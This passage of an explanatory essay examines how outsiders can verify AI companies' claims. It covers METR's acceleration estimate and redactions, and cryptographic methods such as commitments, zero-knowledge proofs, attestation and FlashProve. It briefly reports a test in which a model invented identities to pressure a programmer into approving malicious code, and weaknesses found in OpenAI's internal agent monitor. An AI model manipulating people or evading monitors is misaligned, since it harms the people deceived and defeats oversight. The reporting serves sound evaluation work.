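The confidence interval accounts for random variation in the scores, but not for the possibility that METR chose the wrong way to analyse them. Depending on that choice, the estimates in the third row range from 1.1, which would mean Anthropic hardly sped up at all, to 2.9, which would mean it made almost three years of its earlier progress in one year. Nearly all of these figures suggest a substantial acceleration, so it is much safer to conclude that progress sped up than that it doubled.

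The result also depends on the earlier rate. If a company's score rose by 19 points in the past year and by 10 points a year before that, its progress is 1.9 times as fast. If the earlier rise was 13.5 points a year, the figure drops to 1.4. METR got a lower estimate when it included other developers. It suggested that this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its rivals do.

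METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though it was very unsure of the number. It was more confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't a cause. It thought other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but researchers at the company described "signs of life".

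News coverage dropped some of these qualifications. Associated Press' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens by saying Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had estimated improvement on tasks with clear answers and said the link to broader abilities was uncertain. Anthropic's models were also getting close to full marks on many of its tests, which makes further progress harder to measure.

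There are two reasons to take the estimate seriously despite its wide range. First, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, so it is unlikely to have read one into the data. Second, the team had access to Anthropic's internal models, which outsiders without access couldn't include. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at the public models could have argued that Anthropic's rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from one jump. That argument fails once the internal models are included.

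Anthropic has reasons both to exaggerate and to play down the pace of AI progress. Fast progress impresses investors and supports Dario Amodei's argument that the industry should slow down, but it also brings a company closer to the danger levels in its own safety rules.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements about its speed with what the company had written privately. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company said in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as without AI. The company added that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its main software.

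A reader of that statement couldn't tell whether the speed-up was closer to 1.2 or 1.9. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But the private version also called it "plausible" that the company's overall speed-up exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

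METR was right about the wording. Anthropic's public sentence was probably true, and the company had a reason for it, since it believed its central estimate was on the high side. But with uncertainty this large, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless. The true figure could easily have been on either side of 2, yet Anthropic stated publicly that it was below. METR couldn't have discovered this without access to the private report, because nothing in the public sentence was false.

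The two factors of 2 measure different things, so METR's estimate doesn't by itself contradict Anthropic's. Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI, whereas METR compared recent progress with earlier progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI accounts for a rise from 1 to about 1.7, which is below 2 and fits what Anthropic said. But this calculation leaves out any help that AI was already giving before October 2025, which would raise Anthropic's figure.

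### A warning threshold that Anthropic may have crossed

On the same day as the assessment, METR published a review of another section of Anthropic's August report, on the risks of AI that automates research. METR had read the private version and could compare it with the data it had seen inside the company. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but considers it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold by then.

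These two conclusions are compatible. An early warning threshold should be crossed before there is serious danger, so the risk can still be low when that happens. But a company that wrongly decides it hasn't crossed the threshold may be late in preparing for the next stage.

Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. After comparing the assessment with Anthropic's safety framework, she wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Her view doesn't conflict with the review's more cautious wording, because she was writing in November about the evidence then available, while the review concerned the models of July 15. Her view isn't independent confirmation, since it rests on her colleagues' findings, but anyone can repeat her comparison using the public text and reach a different judgement.

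Anthropic had also changed its threshold for the automation of AI research since its previous risk report. Anthropic sets the threshold, measures its own progress and decides whether it has crossed the threshold. METR's review gave outsiders a second opinion on the measurement and the decision. It is harder to check whether the threshold is in the right place, because that depends on how much warning people would need.

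METR (2026) had anticipated part of this problem in its review, published in May, of the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report. METR objected that the company's argument overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all the work alone. By November, METR was estimating an acceleration of this kind.

### Evidence that only METR could see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment of acceleration. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but it reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

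METR had kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The missing items include key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's training methods were improving, and details of its forecasts and of possible bottlenecks. So the public has METR's conclusion that nothing obvious would stop the acceleration over the next year, but not the analysis of the bottlenecks.

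Anthropic's reason is plausible for much of this material. A rival that knew which training methods had improved fastest, or which bottlenecks didn't matter, would know where to spend its money. People who worry that AI is developing too quickly should be especially reluctant to publish such details. But these details are also trade secrets, which Anthropic would want to protect even if it didn't care about safety. Anthropic alone decided what to redact, and readers can't tell whether every redaction was necessary.

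How much a company hides seems to depend on what is being investigated. Earlier in 2026, METR ran a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents used inside those companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. The pace of research is a more sensitive subject because the best evidence about it is also what competitors most want to know.

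Redactions do more harm when the evidence is hard to interpret. METR says that much of the redacted evidence on acceleration could plausibly be read in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Other experts with the same data might have produced different estimates, but the public has only METR's reading. METR acknowledges that people have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

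METR warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. The review was a sensible precaution, but it was internal to METR.

Mowshowitz thinks METR could have made a stronger public argument with the redacted evidence. That may be so, since METR says this evidence was the most informative. But METR had already taken it into account when it settled on "about twice", so the redactions give readers no reason to raise their own estimate above METR's.

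A British committee has asked for the unredacted report. Someone with no stake in Anthropic or METR could then check whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusion and whether the redactions fit the company's reason for them. The committee could publish the findings without revealing the redacted material. A British body can't easily force an American company to hand over a document, but the US Congress could, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal that it subpoena Anthropic. Members of Congress would still need technical help to interpret data that left METR's specialists uncertain. Companies may also be able to use cryptography to prove some facts without revealing the figures behind them.

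### Which claims the evaluators could check

In September 2026, before Anthropic announced its new terms, a group of experts argued in an open letter that evaluators lacked the means to verify safety. METR has since published work that answers part of this complaint. With enough access, a small team could check some important claims in less than three months, though how well it could do so depended on the kind of claim.

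Evaluators have had the most success with measurements. METR's review of the February report found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It also criticised the survey's size and the framing of its questions. Small surveys are weak evidence even when the answers are counted correctly. If all ten people in a random sample say that a model can't do a job, up to a quarter of the staff might still disagree. METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but other evidence, including its own tests of the model, led it to accept that the risk was very low.

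As a result of this review, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines they had discussed. METR also published its original review alongside an updated one, so readers could see what it had objected to before the company responded. Publishing only the updated review would have made the company's first draft look better than it was.

Outside tests can also reveal behaviour that a company's general assurances don't mention. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic disclosed that during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real programmer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations hadn't found evidence of real-world harm. The incident is good evidence that the model could behave this way in a test, but weaker evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

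Claims about internal procedures are harder to confirm, but evaluators can show that a safeguard has weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor the AI agents working inside the company. Bot Mutiny reports that they found weaknesses in the system as it was on and before July 21. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR hadn't verified this. Until someone repeats the tests, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own account of the fixes.

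Past conduct has been harder still to establish, because the company decides which records to open. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the project. METR hadn't reached any conclusion, so Anthropic wasn't suppressing a finding, though it knows its own figures and could have guessed what METR would find. The figures are also commercially valuable, so the decision doesn't prove that they are embarrassing. Any claim Anthropic makes about how much of its computing power goes to safety is still a self-report.

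The experts' complaint is strongest for claims about safety as a whole. METR's agreement that catastrophic risk was low is a well-informed judgement and deserves more weight than the company's own, but it isn't a measurement that another team could repeat. Cotra's objection to auditing such claims still applies, because there is still no agreement on what evidence would be enough to show that a model is safe.

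The finding also covers only the models that Anthropic had on July 15, and METR published it 113 days later. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, it made as much progress in those 113 days as it would previously have made in more than seven months. An evaluator would have had to start again to say whether the newest internal models were safe.

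## Checking a claim without seeing the secret behind it

Publishing the evidence for a claim can help an attacker or reveal a trade secret, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for redacting METR's assessment. A company may therefore be telling the truth but have no obvious way to prove it. Cryptographers and computer scientists have found ways to prove some facts without revealing the evidence behind them. These methods would have been little help with the claim that worried many people in early December 2026.

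### A weakness that nobody would name

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". They had told the US government, but they didn't name the algorithms, describe their methods or give the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the new US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

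The companies had a reason for secrecy, since criminals might use the method before anyone could replace the affected systems. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described attacks on the proposed signature scheme HAWK and on a weakened version of the cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use.

Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that nobody had said whether the December findings broke the affected standards or only weakened some of the mathematical assumptions behind them. People speculated online that banks might be exposed within days.

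Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed the discovery two days before the joint statement. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists the discovery was "new" and "valid", according to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The agency had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse wouldn't identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

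A reader who believes that the weakness exists is relying on two companies and two governments. Whitehouse's "valid" is a second opinion only if British mathematicians checked the attack themselves rather than accepting an American assessment, and it isn't clear from his reported remarks which they did. The reader relies on the same four parties for the claim that there is no immediate threat, and all of them want to avoid a panic. Only the companies have vouched for the claim that they made the discoveries separately.

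These parties' actions are better evidence than their reassurances. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, and the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up theirs. Both steps are expensive, so the finding is probably serious. But the British agency kept its existing 2030 deadline for the most important systems, which suggests it doesn't expect an imminent collapse.

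The companies could not have offered stronger proof without revealing more. On his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that a full attack is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys and forges signatures. The companies could also have kept the code private and forged a signature for a key that outsiders chose. But either demonstration would have revealed which algorithm was broken, and that was part of the secret.

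### Hash commitments

A company can record what it knows today and reveal it later. It runs a document through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to work out the file from its fingerprint or to find two files with the same fingerprint.

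Suppose a company's model fails 12 of 1,000 safety tests, and the company wants to keep the result private until a review ends. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the fingerprint of the text "12" begins 6b51d431 and that of "13" begins 3fdba35f. If the company publishes the fingerprint of "12" and later announces 13 failures, everyone can see that it changed the number.

But there are only 1,001 possible results, so an outsider could quickly calculate every fingerprint and find the match. The company therefore adds a long random code to the "12" before hashing it. When the review ends, the company publishes the number and the code so anyone can repeat the calculation.

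Readers still have to trust the hash function and the date of publication. They also need to know how many commitments the company made, because it could commit separately to 12, 40 and 90 failures and later reveal whichever suited it. The company can also commit to a false number.

The method works well for disputes about who knew something first. If Mestre's team in Copenhagen had posted fingerprints of its drafts as it wrote them, it could now prove when it described the viral pattern, without having published anything early. Anthropic and OpenAI could likewise have posted the fingerprint of a report on the December weaknesses. It would later show what they knew by that date, but nobody could have used it in December to check whether the report was right.

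### Zero-knowledge proofs

Opening a hash commitment reveals the whole secret, but a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about the secret is true without revealing the secret.

A colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. He hides them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again, and she says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers he can be confident that the colours differ, though he still doesn't know which ball is red.

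Cryptographers require three properties of such a proof:

- **Completeness:** an honest person can prove a true statement. The friend can see the colours, so she always answers correctly.
- **Soundness:** a cheat has almost no chance of proving a false statement. Here the chance is one in a million, and more rounds would reduce it further.
- **Secrecy, or zero knowledge:** the checker learns only that the statement is true.

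The man can't convince anybody else by showing a video of the game, because he and his friend could have agreed on the swaps beforehand. In a proof that the public can check, software replaces his choices with the output of a hash function, which the person making the proof can't control.

An AI company might use this method to prove that the model with a certain fingerprint refused at least 95% of the requests in a file with another fingerprint. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model or the requests, but they have to trust the mathematics, the checking software and the rule for deciding what counts as a refusal. Someone also has to establish that the fingerprints belong to the model on sale and to a sensible set of requests.

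Anthropic could in principle use this method to prove that a speed-up figure follows from a hidden set of test scores, but not that METR had interpreted ambiguous evidence sensibly, because that judgment doesn't follow a fixed calculation.

### Hardware attestation

Zero-knowledge proofs need a lot of computing. Hardware attestation needs much less, but it requires trust in a chip and its maker. When a suitable chip loads a program, it calculates the program's fingerprint and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The customer compares the signed fingerprint with that of the software the company says it runs. Even if they match, someone still has to read that software to check that it does what the company claims.

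Attestation could help customers check promises about privacy. Kang (2026) notes in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that AI services offer "zero data retention" but give users no evidence that their software enforces it. In November, the security company Dragos reported privacy failures at several services, some involving requests that customers had marked for zero retention. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many such services, then removed 125 of its connections from the zero-retention list. With attestation, a customer could check that the program handling a request was one that outsiders had examined, but the request could still be copied before it reached the chip.

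Attestation's guarantee holds only within limits that the manufacturer declares. For Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, it doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. The company being checked may well keep the chips in its own building, where it would have the best opportunity to tamper with them. Attestation therefore protects well against a careless supplier, but a government that suspects deliberate cheating would also need inspectors to examine the chips.

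### Proofs that a computer can check

Whether a mathematical proof is valid doesn't depend on how it was found, so OpenAI can keep its models secret and still prove theorems to the world. On November 24, it released a 111-page proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, so multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps. The long-standing conjecture was that this could be done almost as fast as writing the numbers down (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

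OpenAI also wrote the proof of the exponent in Lean, a language for expressing mathematics precisely enough that a program can check every step. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes how outsiders rebuilt all 592 parts of OpenAI's Lean project and ran them through two separate checking programs. Both accepted all 95,910 definitions and theorems. A reader can accept this result without trusting OpenAI, but still has to trust the checkers and be satisfied that the Lean statement matches the theorem people care about.

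People have to check that a statement in Lean means what readers think it means. Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for counting numbers, so a formula can mean something different in Lean from what readers expect. A theorem can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions, as "every unicorn can fly" is true if there are no unicorns. Go Check Yourself built an example to rule this out for one of OpenAI's supporting results. It also found that OpenAI's Lean files didn't extend that result to general Boolean circuits, a standard model of computation, and added a formal link.

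Checking a theorem's statement is sometimes far easier than reading its proof. In August, Claude took about 11 days to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms and left no steps unproved. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group that helped build the platform for the project, put the result at 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines. Someone reading a line a second for eight hours a day would need about 15 months to finish it. But the theorem can be stated in one sentence: for any whole number n above 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ.

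Claims about security are harder to state correctly. Green warns that Lean proofs of subtle attacks are highly sensitive to how the theorem is worded, and that human experts often have to check the wording.

### Which model answered?

A customer who sends a question to an AI service can't see which model answers it. *NANOZK* (Wang, 2026) lists several ways the service could cheat: use a cheaper model, store the model's numbers less precisely to save computation, or send back an old answer.

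The simplest test is to compare answers statistically. Suppose a customer repeatedly asks for a random number from 1 to 10, and knows that the genuine model picks 7 in 40% of cases while a cheaper one picks it in 30%. The customer accepts the service as genuine if at least 35% of the answers are 7. With about 245 answers, this rule has a 5% chance of rejecting the genuine model and a 5% chance of accepting the cheaper one. If the service uses the cheaper model for only a fifth of its requests, the share of 7s falls only to 38%, and the customer needs about 6,400 answers. The test needs no help from the service, but a service that recognises the unusual question can send it to the genuine model. A harmless change to the model's instructions could also alter the answers.

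If the model's files are public, a checker can run some of the requests again. Comparing the text alone is unreliable because different chips round numbers slightly differently, and a tiny difference can change a word. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the service instead records a compact fingerprint of the numbers inside the model as it works. Unlike SHA-256, this method gives similar fingerprints for similar numbers, so small rounding differences don't matter. In the paper's experiments, it detected every change to the model, the request or the numerical precision and raised no false alarms. The fingerprint takes only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, the word fragments that models process. But the checker needs a copy of the model, so customers can't use the method on a model whose files are secret.

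### FlashProve

Anthropic built the prototype FlashProve with researchers from several universities and companies to verify which model produced a response while keeping the model secret. As Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes, the provider publishes a commitment to one exact model, then sends each response with a zero-knowledge proof that this model produced it.

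Anthropic tested the prototype on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives most of the measurements.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Preparing the commitment | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
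| Making proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | 17 to 21 seconds on an ordinary processor |
| Chip time, compared with just running the model | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

FlashProve is much faster than earlier methods. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than running a model normally. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. At its usual speed, FlashProve needs about nine seconds of chip time, but it reaches that speed by handling 24 requests together, so each proof takes almost four minutes to arrive. Razzaq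 (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, adds that FlashProve can't handle requests longer than 1,024 tokens, which excludes most work with long documents.

Proving every answer would be too expensive for most services, but proving a random sample could be affordable. If a customer randomly picks one answer in 1,000 after receiving them all, the proofs add about 7% to the chip time. If the service used the wrong model for 1% of a million answers, the chance that 1,000 random checks would miss all of those answers is about 1 in 23,000.

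FlashProve's code is public, so other people can repeat the measurements. Attestable, a competing project, reported 53 tokens a second on a smaller model, but noze found that as of August 12 outsiders could not run its tests.

Users of FlashProve still have to trust some of its software. Anthropic used Lean to prove that its method has the three properties of a zero-knowledge proof, partly because Claude had helped build the system and Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The two programs for checking proofs, a fast one and a slower one written in Lean, agreed on every test. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that its paper, its Lean version and the running code all match. The program that makes the proofs hasn't been formally checked. An error there shouldn't let a false proof past a sound checker, but it might leak information about the secret model.

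Outside evaluators could use a system like this to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get. SecureBio, for example, had to rely on OpenAI to supply the right versions. But a proof about the model alone wouldn't cover the filters around it, which a provider could remove without changing the model's fingerprint.

### The limits of a valid proof

These methods can show that someone ran a stated calculation on stated inputs, but a company could still choose inputs that make it look good. Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests on average, and the company tests it on 20 different sets of 100 requests. The best set will typically show about 95 or 96 refusals, and the company could publish a valid proof of that score. To prevent this, the company should commit to the model first, and an outsider should then choose the requests.

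A proof also can't show that a company has declared all its chips. Anthropic suggests that provable inference could help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development, because regulators could confirm that chips were answering users and not training a new model. But if a company has 100,000 chips and declares 90,000, every proof from the declared chips could be valid while the other 10,000 train a secret model. Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem in Iraq, where the declared material was in order. To find undeclared chips, inspectors would need to check sales records and electricity use, and visit buildings.

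No proof about past calculations can guarantee that a promise will be kept. A service that proves it used an approved model on Friday can replace it on Saturday, although customers who demand new proofs every day would soon notice. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. Anyone who connects to their websites next July will be able to see which encryption those sites use, but only someone with access will be able to check the companies' internal systems.
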